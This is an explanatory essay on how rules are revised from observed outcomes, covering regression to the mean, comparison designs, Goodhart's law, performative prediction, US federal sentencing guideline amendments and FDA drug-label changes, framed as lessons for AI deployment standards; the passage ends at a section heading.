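# Revising Rules from Observed Outcomes: What AI Deployment Standards Can Learn from Sentencing, Drug Labels, Building Codes and Vehicle Safety

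## How rules are revised from outcomes, and three ways the evidence misleads

An outcome-feedback loop is a cycle in which a body applies a rule, measures the results and amends the rule in response. Regulators, courts, standards committees and companies all run versions of it, some on a fixed schedule and some only when a disaster forces them to. In the United States, federal sentencing guidelines, drug safety labels, building codes and vehicle safety rules have all changed this way. Their record matters to anyone writing a deployment standard for AI, which is a requirement that an AI system must meet before its developer may release it or keep it in use. Such a standard may be imposed by law, by a standards body or by the company itself.

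Revising a rule from its outcomes is a loop with six steps. Someone writes the rule. Officials apply it, check whether people comply, and measure the outcome they hoped to change. They then work out how much of the change the rule caused, and finally keep, amend or drop it. A crackdown on speeding in Connecticut shows all six steps, and the psychologist Donald Campbell made it a textbook case of how the fifth goes wrong. According to Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered an unusually severe crackdown after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Licence suspensions for speeding jumped, so the state was applying the rule. Speeding violations fell as a share of all traffic violations, which suggests that drivers complied, though nobody had sampled traffic speeds. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 in a year. Ribicoff inferred that the crackdown had saved 40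 lives, a cut of 12.3%, and declared it worthwhile.

Campbell concluded in the end that the crackdown did some good. He did not think the governor's two numbers were evidence for it.

### Planned adaptation

Many rules change without anyone going through the middle steps. A rule fails to stop a visible disaster, or its opponents prevail, and events force a revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, call this "reality bites back". They contrast it with planned adaptation, which requires a prior government commitment to re-evaluate the policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for the re-evaluation.

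The researchers searched US federal regulation, mostly in environment, health and safety, and found 32 initiatives that were supposed to have rule revision built in, of which five qualified. More than half failed the first check, which was whether an agency had carried out the initiative and whether it affected the substance of rules. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had been kept. A few agencies had changed rules without trying to find out what effect the old ones had. Several others had studied the effects of their rules but had not revised them in response. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, had published a series of studies on its past rules, but the staff interviewed did not know of any case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

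The five that remained were the national air quality standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of drugs already on the market, and two sets of nutrition guidelines, one for people and one for animals. The air quality process is the most developed. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists vets the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after lawsuits. Even so, the standard for airborne particles moved from total soot to particles under 10 micrometres, then to particles under 2.5, as studies tied the smaller ones more closely to illness.

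That feedback comes more from science in general than from the rule itself, because the reviewers assess how particles affect people and don't have to assess what the previous limit achieved. The air safety programme is closer to an outcome-feedback loop, because investigators examine crashes of aircraft that regulators had already certified.

McCray and colleagues offer conjectures about why they found so few cases of planned adaptation, some of them from conversations with officials. People may not take a rule seriously if it might soon be relaxed, and reversing a rule may look weak. Agencies short of money for new rules may see re-examining old ones as a luxury, and firms may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that changes. Where planned adaptation did take hold, the push generally came from outside the agency. All five programmes also separate the people who assess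 the evidence from the people who decide whether to change the rule. The survey was informal, and McCray and colleagues expected that others might find more cases, so five is a rough minimum. I would put more weight on their point that nobody has much reason to pay for research on a rule everyone treats as permanent, whereas a scheduled review sets a date by which the research will be useful.

Interest has since spread to newer technologies. The International Risk Governance Council's January 2016 conference included sessions on autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, according to its report, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018).

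### Lag, confounding and behavioural response

A scheduled review guarantees that someone looks at the evidence. It does nothing to make the evidence good, and three problems recur.

Lag is the time it takes to get usable evidence of a rule's results after the rule takes effect, plus the time it then takes to amend the rule. A primary school that changes how it teaches reading would have a lag of eight years if it waited six years for its pupils' secondary-school results and another two until it next bought textbooks.

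Confounding occurs when something other than the rule causes a difference in outcomes that looks like the rule's effect. A café bans laptops in the same week that the office across the road closes. Takings fall, and the owner blames the ban.

Behavioural response occurs when people or firms change what they do because of a rule, and this alters the outcomes or data used to judge it. For example, a supermarket reserves one till for customers with ten items or fewer, and shoppers begin to split a full trolley into two baskets. The number of small baskets is then no longer a reliable measure of how many small purchases people want to make.

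Connecticut had all of these problems. The year 1956 might have been unusually dry, or drivers might have bought more seat belts. Some drivers who lost their licences drove anyway, and arrests for driving while suspended rose markedly as a share of suspensions. Judges may have become more lenient because the penalty was so harsh, though the evidence for this is marginal. The figures for 1957, 1958 and 1959, which came long after the governor had announced his result, did most to persuade Campbell that the crackdown had worked.

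Errors in measuring exposure, the amount of use over which harms could occur, can also mislead. Analysts divide road deaths by miles driven to get a death rate, and they estimated those miles from fuel use and an assumed fuel economy. Slower cars burn less fuel per mile, so if the crackdown slowed traffic, the estimate of miles driven would fall even if people drove as far as before, and the death rate would look higher than it was.

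### Regression to the mean

Suppose that incidents average 100 a year and the underlying risk stays constant. One year, by chance, there are 120. The public is alarmed and the regulator issues a rule. The expected count for the next year is still 100, because the risk has not changed. If 100 incidents occur, the regulator can report a fall of 17% even if the rule had no effect.

If incidents occur independently and average 100 a year, a count of 120 or more occurs by chance about once in 35 years in any one series, and at least once in a decade in roughly one series in four. A regulator that watches dozens of series will see several such years. Comparison with such a year also distorts the apparent effect of rules that do change incident rates. After a year with 120 incidents, a rule that cuts the expected count by 10%, to 90, appears to cut incidents by 25%, and a rule that raises it by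 10%, to 110, still appears to cut them by 8%.

This happens because officials tend to act after the worst year, so the "before" figure poorly represents earlier years. Campbell thought this was the most common form of self-deception in research on reforms. In Connecticut, the sharpest change in the whole series was the rise just before the crackdown, and that rise probably prompted it. The celebrated drop in 1956 was smaller than the rises of 1952–53 and 1954–55, and barely larger than several earlier and later drops. Campbell advised honest administrators to study the record of earlier years and, if a spike could explain any later gain, to delay the reform for a year or two. He noted that an official who needs a success whatever the truth can use the same reasoning to start the reform in the worst year and the worst place.

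### Three ways to build a comparison

To judge a rule, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it. Random assignment gives the best estimate, but legislatures seldom apply laws to people at random. Three substitutes are common, and each rests on an assumption that the data alone cannot prove.

An interrupted time series uses data only from the place that adopted the rule. The analyst projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened after the rule took effect. This assumes that the trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, including how records were kept. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police, reported petty thefts rose sharply because his reforms had also changed how crimes were recorded. Recorded homicides, which are harder to leave out of the records, barely changed. The method works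 best for rules that take effect abruptly, because the effect of a gradual rule is hard to separate from other changes.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group of cases not subject to the rule. If incidents fall from 120 to 100 where the rule applies and from 110 to 95 where it does not, the analyst subtracts the second fall from the first and credits the rule with five fewer incidents. This assumes that, without the rule, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Campbell made essentially this comparison between Connecticut and four similar states over several years. Deaths fell in the other states too in 1956, but Connecticut's rate kept dropping faster than theirs afterwards. A comparison group does not remove regression to the mean if the rule followed a spike in only one of the groups.

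Matching compares each case under the rule with a similar case outside it, based on age, size, location or other recorded traits. It assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both who comes under the rule and what happens to them. Matching on past outcomes can make a useless rule look harmful. Suppose a new inspection rule covers factories that average 140 incidents a year and exempts factories that average 100, and an analyst pairs factories from each group that had 120 last year. If the variation within each group is due to chance, the inspected factories in these pairs had unusually few incidents last year and the exempt ones had unusually many. Next year the inspected factories return to an average of 140 and the exempt ones to 100, so a rule that had no effect seems to have caused 40 extra incidents per factory.

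All of this requires a comparison group that is not under the rule. The Connecticut comparison was possible only because states set their own policies, and Campbell urged central governments to deliberately vary how they introduce a reform so that there is still a group to compare against.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

A comparison group helps against confounding, but it helps much less when people change their behavior because of the rule. Three writers gave this problem the names still used for it.

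The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known warning of this kind at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. He suggested that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that he was discussing the new practice of targeting the money supply and regarded the line as a throwaway. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine. It held under the institutions of the time, and the new policy changes them.

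Campbell warned in his 1969 article that policymakers tend to aim at improving social indicators instead of solving the problems those indicators imperfectly measure. His later, harsher version, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more a number is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it measures. Police under pressure to solve more crimes, for example, have offered burglars lighter treatment for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which the burglars probably never committed.

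The Lucas critique applies even when nobody cheats. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the statistical relations in economic models reflect people's best decisions under the policy of the day, so a new policy changes those relations. For example, past data may show that higher inflation goes with more output, but if a government raises inflation permanently to exploit this, people come to expect it and the extra output disappears. The logic is hard to fault, but empirical tests have often failed to detect the shift it predicts, so a rule-maker has to ask how strong the behavioural response is in the case at hand.

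### Performative prediction

A mathematical version arrived with Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. They wrote about predictive models, such as one with which a bank scores loan applicants, but the framework fits any rule with adjustable numbers. Write θ for those numbers, ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss that rule θ incurs on a case Z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once θ is in force. Revision from outcomes then looks like this:

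θ(t+1) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(t))

The next rule is whichever one would have done best on the data the current rule produced, but the new rule will produce different data.

A rule is a stable point if fitting a new rule to the data it generates gives the same rule back. The best rule is the one with the lowest loss on the data that it would itself generate. A toy example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that the two can differ. A coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a visible feature equal to +1 or −1 and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. The forecaster predicts ½ + θX and tries to minimise squared error. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the best is μ/(1 − 2ε).

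If μ and ε are both 0.2 and the first rule is fitted to data from before any forecast, successive revisions give θ = 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settle at 0.25. The forecast for X = 1 is then 75% heads, which matches the true frequency. However, the loss is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the forecast is 83% and the true frequency is 77%. This forecast is overconfident but scores slightly better, because the overconfidence makes the coin more predictable. Whether that makes it the better rule depends on the loss. A regulator that scored itself on how predictable outcomes were would be rewarded for steering people, so it would do better to score harm.

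The gap can be much worse than this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the stable point is the worst rule available. With one convenient choice of constants, each revision multiplies θ by 0.75, and the loss on the data the rule itself produces is −0.25θ². A rule-maker who begins at θ = 1 moves to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and the loss rises each time toward its maximum at θ = 0, even though every revision is correct for the data available at the time. The paper compares a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed.

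A review will not easily reveal the mistake either. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that reviewers can check whether a rule is stable using only data collected under that rule, but to check whether it is the best rule, they must know what would happen under all the others. The survey also distinguishes performative prediction from Goodhart's law. When a navigation app causes a traffic jam by sending a concert crowd down the fastest road, no driver has manipulated anything.

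Repeated revision also does not always lead to a stable rule. The 2020 proof of convergence requires a well-behaved loss function and a population that reacts only weakly and smoothly to changes in the rule. Rules with a cut-off usually break the smoothness condition, because a small change in a score can abruptly change how a doctor treats a patient. The original framework also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) drops that assumption because groups learn about a rule and adapt at different speeds. Outcomes can therefore keep changing under a fixed rule. This makes lag hard to distinguish from behavioural response, because early data describe people who are still adjusting.

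More recent work drops the smoothness condition by letting the institution choose at random among several rules. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods reaches stability when averaged over this random choice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of rules the institution must try to roughly d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable quantities and ε is now the permitted error. They also prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when the permitted error is small. For ten quantities and an error of 1%, the formula gives about 46 rules, ignoring constants. A large platform might try that many in a year or two, but a body that amends its rules annually would need decades, and it might also have to explain why similar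 people faced different rules.

People's responses to a rule can hide its success as well as its failure. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted and give them extra follow-up care. If the care works, the patients stay well and the predictions look like false alarms. A prediction of death can wrongly look correct if doctors withdraw treatment because of it and the patient dies. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. One remedy is a hold-out group, whose members receive standard care whatever the model predicts, so that the predictions don't affect their outcomes. In the readmission case, that means withholding the extra follow-up from some patients the hospital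 believes are at high risk.

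## Federal sentencing guidelines: amendments tested against reoffending

The United States Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, writes the guidelines that federal judges consult at sentencing. Courts cannot assign prison terms at random to test whether longer ones prevent crime, but the Commission has found a partial substitute. Three times since 2007 it has lowered the guideline sentences for drug offences and allowed judges to shorten the terms of people already in prison. Its researchers then compared the people released early with similar people who had served their full terms shortly before.

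### How the Commission amends a guideline

The guidelines use a grid of offence levels and criminal history categories to give a sentencing range in months. The offence level goes up or down with facts such as the weight of drugs or the use of a weapon. The criminal history category, from I to VI, is based on the defendant's earlier sentences. The ranges have been advisory since a Supreme Court decision in 2005, but judges must still calculate them before choosing a sentence.

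The U.S. Code's *Duties of the Commission* requires the Commission to review and revise the guidelines periodically, "in consideration of comments and data coming to its attention". Prosecutors, federal defenders, probation officers, the prison service and the judiciary's policy-making body must each report to it in writing at least once a year on how the guidelines are working. An amendment needs the votes of at least four commissioners, who can submit it to Congress, with reasons, up to 1 May. It takes effect at least 180 days later and by 1 November at the latest, unless Congress passes a law to change or reject it, so even an urgent amendment waits about six months after submission.

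When an amendment lowers a recommended prison term, the commissioners must also decide whether to make it retroactive, so that people already serving such terms may benefit. Judges cannot apply an amendment to old cases without the Commission's approval. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff memo *Retroactivity Impact Analysis of Certain 2026 Amendments* (2026) lists the factors that commissioners traditionally weigh: the purpose of the amendment, the size of the change and the difficulty of applying it to old cases.

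The same statute requires the court in every criminal case to send the Commission, within 30 days of judgment, the charging document, any plea agreement, the presentence report, the judgment and the judge's written reasons, along with the defendant's age, race and sex. The Commission reports to Congress each year on districts that have not complied. It therefore has a nearly complete record of how courts apply the rules. For fiscal year 2024 it had full guideline information on 58,526 cases, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Prison and Sentencing Impact Assessments for 2026 Guideline Amendments* (2026).

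Staff can use these files to recalculate a past year's sentences under a proposed rule. Before the 2014 drug amendment, they did this for 24,968 traffickers sentenced in fiscal 2012. They estimated that the change would affect 69.9% of such defendants and cut their average sentence from 62 months to 51 (Hunt, Rutter and Kostyshak, *Retroactivity & Recidivism*, 2020). Such a forecast assumes that prosecutors, defendants and judges would have behaved the same way under the new rule.

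The court's file ends at sentencing, so the Commission has to wait and then obtain criminal records from the FBI to learn what happened after release.

### From crack cocaine to all drugs

Federal statutes set minimum prison terms for drug trafficking by weight, with a minimum of five years above one quantity and ten years above a larger one. The original guidelines set their ranges slightly above these minimums. The quantity that triggered the five-year (60-month) minimum led to a range of 63 to 78 months for a defendant in the lowest criminal history category. The extra months left room for a discount meant to encourage defendants to plead guilty or help prosecutors.

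In 2007 the Commission lowered the offense levels for crack cocaine by two and left those for other drugs unchanged. If defendants had been pleading guilty because of the extra months those two levels added, fewer crack defendants should have done so after the cut. But the rates at which they pleaded guilty or gave prosecutors substantial help stayed stable.

The Commission also made the reduction in crack sentences retroactive and followed the people who left prison early. It found no statistically significant difference in reoffending between them and people who had served their full terms, after either two years or five. The Commission's summary sheet, *Retroactivity and Recidivism*, reports rates of 43.3% for those who left early and 47.8% for the others.

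On 10 April 2014 the commissioners voted unanimously to lower the offense levels for all drugs by two, relying on both findings. The quantity that triggers a 60-month minimum now leads to a guideline range of 51 to 63 months. The full cycle, from the first cut through measured outcomes to the second cut, took about seven years. Most of that time went to follow-up, because the first early releases under the crack cut came in March 2008 and a five-year record could not exist before 2013.

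Both findings had weaknesses. The check on guilty pleas compared crack cases before and after the cut, so anything else that changed in those years could have hidden an effect. It also covered only how defendants responded, so it could not have caught prosecutors adjusting the drug quantities they alleged. The reoffending result came from one drug, and the commissioners had to assume it would hold for heroin or methamphetamine. That assumption was unsafe without checking, because people convicted of crack offences reoffend more than most other traffickers.

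### The 2020 study of early release

In July 2014 the commissioners voted to make the all-drugs cut retroactive as well, but delayed any releases until 1 November 2015. The delay gave judges time to review each case for danger to the public, and the prison service time to place people in halfway houses and re-entry programmes. Staff had estimated that about 46,000 people could benefit. By 2020 judges had granted 30,852 reductions, which cut the recipients' average sentence from 146 months to 121.

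Hunt and colleagues studied 7,121 people who left prison under the amendment between 30 October 2015 and 31 May 2016. They compared them with 7,132 people who would have qualified but had finished their full sentences in the preceding 18 months. They matched the two groups on drug type, criminal history category, education, sex, race and age at release. All were US citizens. Reoffending meant a new conviction, a new arrest with no recorded outcome, or a violation of the terms of supervision, within three years of release.

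In the group that left early, 27.9% reoffended, against 30.5% in the comparison group. The median time to the first event was about 15 months in both groups. The early group had a lower rate for every drug type, with gaps ranging from 0.6 percentage points for methamphetamine to 6.8 points for the small mixed category of other drugs. Hunt and colleagues concluded that there was no statistically significant difference.

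That conclusion depends on a statistical adjustment. Before the adjustment, the reoffending rate was 2.5 points lower for the people who left early, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries with more than 7,000 people in each group. The matched groups still differed in original sentence length, which averaged 128 months for the early group and 89 for the comparison group. People with long sentences accumulate in prison while people with short ones come and go, so a rule that releases many people at once, as this one did with nearly 3,000 on the first weekend, releases an unusual number of long-term prisoners.

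People with longer original sentences reoffended somewhat less in both groups, which made the early releases look better. Once Hunt and colleagues controlled for original sentence length, the early group's odds of reoffending were 5.7% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9% lower to 2.2% higher and a p-value of 0.15. The upper end of that interval is the useful figure for a rule-maker, and it corresponds to a reoffending rate of about 31%, compared with 30.5% in the comparison group. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the study had enough people to rule out a large increase.

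Whether the two groups were comparable depends mainly on how judges decided motions for a shorter sentence. Judges refused 18,913 of the 50,676 motions they had decided, or 37.3%. If all of those refusals were judgments about risk, a comparison between people whom judges had approved and people whom no judge had vetted would be badly confounded.

Most refusals were not on the merits. Legal ineligibility was at least part of the reason in 11,925 cases, and in 1,029 the offence did not involve drugs. These refusals should not bias the result much, because the comparison group also consisted of people who met the legal conditions. Judges refused 4,649 motions on the merits, about 13% of those they either granted or refused on the merits. They cited protection of the public in 552 of these refusals and the person's conduct after sentencing or conviction in 362.

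This screening could account for the early group's apparent advantage, but it could hardly have hidden serious harm. If the refused 13% would have reoffended at a rate of 48%, about the rate for people in the highest criminal history category, including them would raise the early group's rate from 27.9% to 30.5% and eliminate the raw gap. For the true rate to be 35%, more than four in five of the refused would have had to reoffend. This calculation leaves out eligible people who never applied, and it assumes that judges' refusals in all years were typical of the months that Hunt and colleagues studied.

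The screening also limits what the finding supports. Hunt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the eligibility rules and the judges' care. Career offenders, who reoffend at higher rates, were mostly excluded because their ranges come from a different guideline. The study is good evidence for early release after individual review and a year's preparation. But the 2014 amendment also shortened the recommended terms of most people sentenced afterwards, and none of the Commission's three retroactivity studies followed those people.

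A three-year reoffending rate also does not show how much crime occurred because people were released earlier. Those who left early did so 37 months ahead of time on average, slightly longer than the whole follow-up period. About 1,990 of them reoffended, and for around 410 of those the most serious event was a violent offence. Many of these events happened when the person would otherwise have been in prison. An equal reoffending rate after release means that the extra months in prison did not make people less likely to reoffend once out, but early release could still have caused additional crime during those months. The same releases also avoided roughly 22,000 person-years of imprisonment. Weighing that reduction against any additional crime depends on the purposes of punishment, which reoffending data cannot settle.

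The second of the three studies examined an amendment that put the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 into the guidelines, and the reoffending rate was 37.9% in both groups. Three results in the same direction are more persuasive than one, but judges reviewed each case in all three studies, so the same selection effect could have influenced every result.

Hunt and colleagues chose a three-year follow-up period partly to get results sooner. The Commission's broader studies follow people for eight years, which Hunt and colleagues note would have made their analysis more complete but delayed it by another five years. Their report still did not appear until July 2020, more than six years after the vote on the amendment it examined.

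### Criminal history and Amendment 821

For its 2023 changes to criminal history rules, the U.S. Sentencing Commission examined whether its scoring system predicted rearrest, and it dropped or changed the parts that did not. The Commission's *2023 Amendments in Brief* (2023) summarizes these changes, made in Amendment 821.

Defendants receive criminal history points for earlier sentences, and the total determines their criminal history category. Judges also added "status points" if the defendant committed the new offence while still under an earlier sentence, such as probation or parole. Over five years they applied these points in 38% of cases, and in 62% of those the points moved the defendant into a higher category. The score correctly predicted rearrest 65.1% of the time with status points and 64.9% without them. Status points therefore lengthened the recommended sentence for a large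 share of defendants while adding almost nothing to the accuracy of the prediction.

The amendment removed status points for people with six or fewer other points and reduced them by one for people with seven or more. The commissioners kept the remaining points for the second group because they thought the points still served the purposes of a sentence other than prediction.

A second change instead added a distinction within Category I, which had covered people with no criminal history points and people with one. The Commission's studies found that, after release, police rearrested 27% of people with no points, 42% of those with one, 81% of those with thirteen or more, and 49% overall. Amendment 821 lowered the offence level by two for people with no points, unless the offence involved a listed aggravating factor.

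Judges had been reaching the same conclusion. People with no criminal history points made up about a third of the federal caseload in fiscal 2021, and judges sentenced only 39% of them within the guideline range, often explaining that the range overstated their criminal history. Court files provide this evidence within a year or two, and it shows where the people applying a rule disagree with it. Judges can be wrong about who will reoffend, though, so it was useful that the rearrest data supported their view.

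The gap between 27% and 42% shows that the two groups differ in risk, but not how a shorter sentence would affect either. Status points may also have lost some of their predictive value because the rule acted on the prediction, as a hospital does when it treats the patients it expects to return. People with status points often received longer terms because of them and so left prison older, and older people reoffend less. In Hunt and colleagues' comparison group, 47.5% of those released at 30 or younger reoffended, against 11.7% of those released at 61 or older. The loss is unlikely to be large, since many of the added terms were short compared with a lifetime, but the Commission's summary does not estimate it.

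One of the main studies behind the amendment followed people released from prison in 2010 for eight years. Obtaining and analysing the records took another three years, and the study came out in September 2021. For much of the time between 2019 and 2022, the Commission had too few members to amend anything. It adopted the amendment in April 2023, and the change took effect that November, more than thirteen years after most of the people in the study had left prison. They had been sentenced before 2010, some of them long before, under older versions of the guidelines.

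Evidence on the new rule will take just as long. Someone who received a four-year sentence in late 2023 will leave prison in about 2027, and an eight-year follow-up would end in 2035.

### When Congress says no

Politics can delay a rule change for longer than it takes to gather the evidence. For years federal law set the same ten-year minimum sentence for 50 grams of crack cocaine as for 5,000 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio of 100 to 1. In 1995 the Sentencing Commission voted four to three to treat equal weights equally. Congress rejected the amendment, along with a change to the money-laundering guidelines, and President Clinton signed the rejection into law on 30 October, two days before amendments usually take effect.

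*Amending the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (Sidhu, 2025), a Congressional Research Service summary, reports that Congress rejected only these two of the more than 800 amendments proposed from 1987 to 2024. The veto may matter more than that count suggests, because commissioners can decline to submit amendments they expect Congress to reject. After 1995 the Commission waited twelve years to lower the crack guidelines, and then lowered them by only two levels. Congress reduced the crack-to-powder ratio to about 18 to 1 in the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010.

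### Prosecutors and the 280-gram threshold

The 2010 Act raised the amount of crack that triggers a ten-year minimum from 50 grams to 280. Congress set that threshold, and the Commission then adjusted its guidelines to match. The change is the best evidence we have of how people in the sentencing system respond to a new threshold.

Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, examined the amounts of crack recorded in federal cases. Before 2010, 280 grams had no special legal meaning, and cases did not cluster there. Afterwards the share of cases at or just above 280 grams rose sharply, and it rose much more for black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. The added cases seem to have come mainly from defendants whom prosecutors would earlier have charged with 60 to 280 grams.

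The drug quantity that counts at sentencing need not match what police seize. Prosecutors can rely on informants' testimony about earlier sales, and in a conspiracy case they can attribute the group's total to each member. Tuttle looked for other sources of the clustering, but data on drug use and selling, state convictions and drug seizures did not show dealers or police shifting towards 280 grams. The clustering did appear in prosecutors' case files, and roughly 20–30% of prosecutors accounted for it.

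In June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* that facts which raise a mandatory minimum must be proved to a stricter standard, and to a jury if the case goes to trial. The stricter standard reduced the practice but did not end it. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016.

The Act lowered sentences overall, though the clustering reduced its effect for some defendants. Tuttle does not present these results as an evaluation of the Act. The racial gap is harder to interpret. Tuttle finds that it remains among defendants who look similar in the records, and that a measure of racial animus in each state can explain most of it. Tuttle calls the evidence of prejudice suggestive, since the correlation could also reflect other differences between states.

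Case files are difficult to use for revising a rule because the rule can affect what they record. The Commission's record of a 2012 case might show 280 grams because the defendant had sold that much, or because a prosecutor had stopped adding once the total reached the threshold. An analyst who took the figures at face value would see more large-scale dealers after 2010 and might conclude that the threshold had been set too low.

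Tuttle could detect the new cluster and attribute it to the law only because the threshold had moved to 280 grams, an amount at which people had no other reason to stop. Most thresholds fall at round amounts such as 50, 100 or 500 grams, where cases would cluster anyway because people estimate and round. A rule-maker who expects people to game a threshold should set it at an unusual number and keep the records from before the change.

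### The 2026 amendments

Most amendments need no evidence about what happens after release. On 16 April 2026 the Commission adopted seven, which took effect on 1 November. One raised the dollar amounts in the fraud, theft, robbery and other tables to account for inflation, for the first time since 2015. Staff estimated that it would have lowered 1,680 sentences in fiscal 2024. Another simplified the rules for defendants convicted on several counts, because the Commission had seen in its training sessions that people found the old rules confusing and sometimes misapplied them. *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the commissioners took no action on a series of larger changes they had been considering.

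The commissioners did not make the inflation adjustment retroactive either, although staff had identified 1,939 people in prison who would have become eligible to ask for a shorter term. In a notice quoted in *Considering Again When the U.S. Sentencing Commission Should Apply Guideline Amendments Retroactively*, the Commission explained that the law requires four commissioners in favour, so three would not have been enough. As a result, researchers will not have a group of people released early under this change to follow. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) announced in August that its priorities for the coming year include a broader evaluation of the guidelines against their statutory purposes and a review of its own procedures.

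In the clearest use of data in the 2026 package, staff counted how often courts had applied each of the guidelines' 298 "specific offence characteristics", which are facts that raise or lower the offence level for a particular crime. The count did not measure outcomes. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), courts had not applied 26 of the characteristics in five fiscal years and had rarely or never applied them in 25 years. The Commission deleted all 26, and no commissioner voted against, according to the transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026).

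Revising guidelines from usage data avoids most of the problems described above. The courts had already sent in the files, so there was no wait for data, and finding that a provision was never used requires no comparison group. Staff expect the deletions to have no effect on sentences or on the prison population. But a count of zero doesn't show whether a provision is useless or was written for a rare event. Some of the 26 provisions belonged to guidelines that courts seldom use for any purpose. One added five offense levels for hijacking an aircraft if someone died.

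## Drug safety labels: one suicide warning kept, another removed

Federal courts must send the Sentencing Commission a file on every sentence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and the wording of their labels, has no record that complete. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects but don't have to, and few people report on a drug that caused no trouble. The agency has since added better sources of evidence, and two warnings about suicide show how much difference they make. One is on the label of every antidepressant, and researchers have argued for two decades about whether it causes deaths. The other was on three weight-loss drugs, and the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove it in January 2026.

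### How a label changes after approval

A drug's label is its prescribing information, a long document for doctors. Its Warnings and Precautions section lists serious risks. For the most serious, the FDA can require a boxed warning, often called a black box warning, at the top of the label.

Trials before approval often involve only a few thousand people, so rarer harms come to light in general use. The FDA approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010, and 71 of them (32%) later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, according to the study abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. The 123 events included 61 new boxed warnings and only three withdrawals. The 4.2 years combines the time until enough patients had taken the drug for a problem to show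 and the time the FDA then took to act, so it can't be used to tell which was longer.

Most suspicions about a drug's safety start with a report. Patients and doctors file reports voluntarily, and manufacturers must pass on any they receive, within 15 days if the event is serious and the label does not already mention it. According to FDA slides, the agency has about 24 million reports, the oldest from 1969. In March 2026 it moved them to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which it is extending to devices, vaccines, food and cosmetics. Staff screen the reports for signals, patterns that may point to a new risk, and publish the signals each quarter in *New Safety Information or Potential Signals*.

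The FDA can test a signal with Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems. Each partner keeps its own records, converted to a common format. The partners run a program from the agency on their own computers and return results instead of patients' files. Insurance claims record filled prescriptions and the diagnoses doctors bill for, so Sentinel can count how many people took a drug as well as how many came to harm. Claims contain little detail about how ill someone was, and *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes an effort to link them with electronic health records.

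Even so, reports remain the main starting point. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* cites a review of more than 2,400 signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% of which rested on epidemiological data. Most of those followed up a suspicion first raised elsewhere.

A third source is a study that the FDA requires of the manufacturer. Bupropion, which doctors prescribe both for depression and to help people stop smoking, is an example. In 2009 the agency added a boxed warning about serious psychiatric effects in people using it to quit smoking and required a large trial. The trial found no increase in these effects compared with placebo or nicotine replacement, even in people with a psychiatric history. In 2016 the FDA moved the information from the box to the label's Warnings and Precautions section, as Arif Khan, Anshu Arora and Aishwarya Prasad recount in Regulation's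 *A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (2026).

A 2007 law lets the FDA require such studies and order new safety labelling. Once the agency notifies a company, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks none is needed. If they can't agree, the FDA can issue an order. Companies can add or strengthen an ordinary warning on their own and get approval afterwards, but they need approval first to weaken one.

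*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) traced 603 signals that the FDA had posted from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 68.5% of them, and 78% of the resolved ones led to regulatory action, according to Physician's Weekly (2022). About 190 signals were still open at least two years after the FDA posted them. Published studies supported only about a third of the regulatory actions, and public Sentinel assessments supported none, according to RAPS's *Study highlights lack of transparency*. The FDA may have had good evidence that it did not publish, but outsiders could not check it.

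### Why a count of reports misleads

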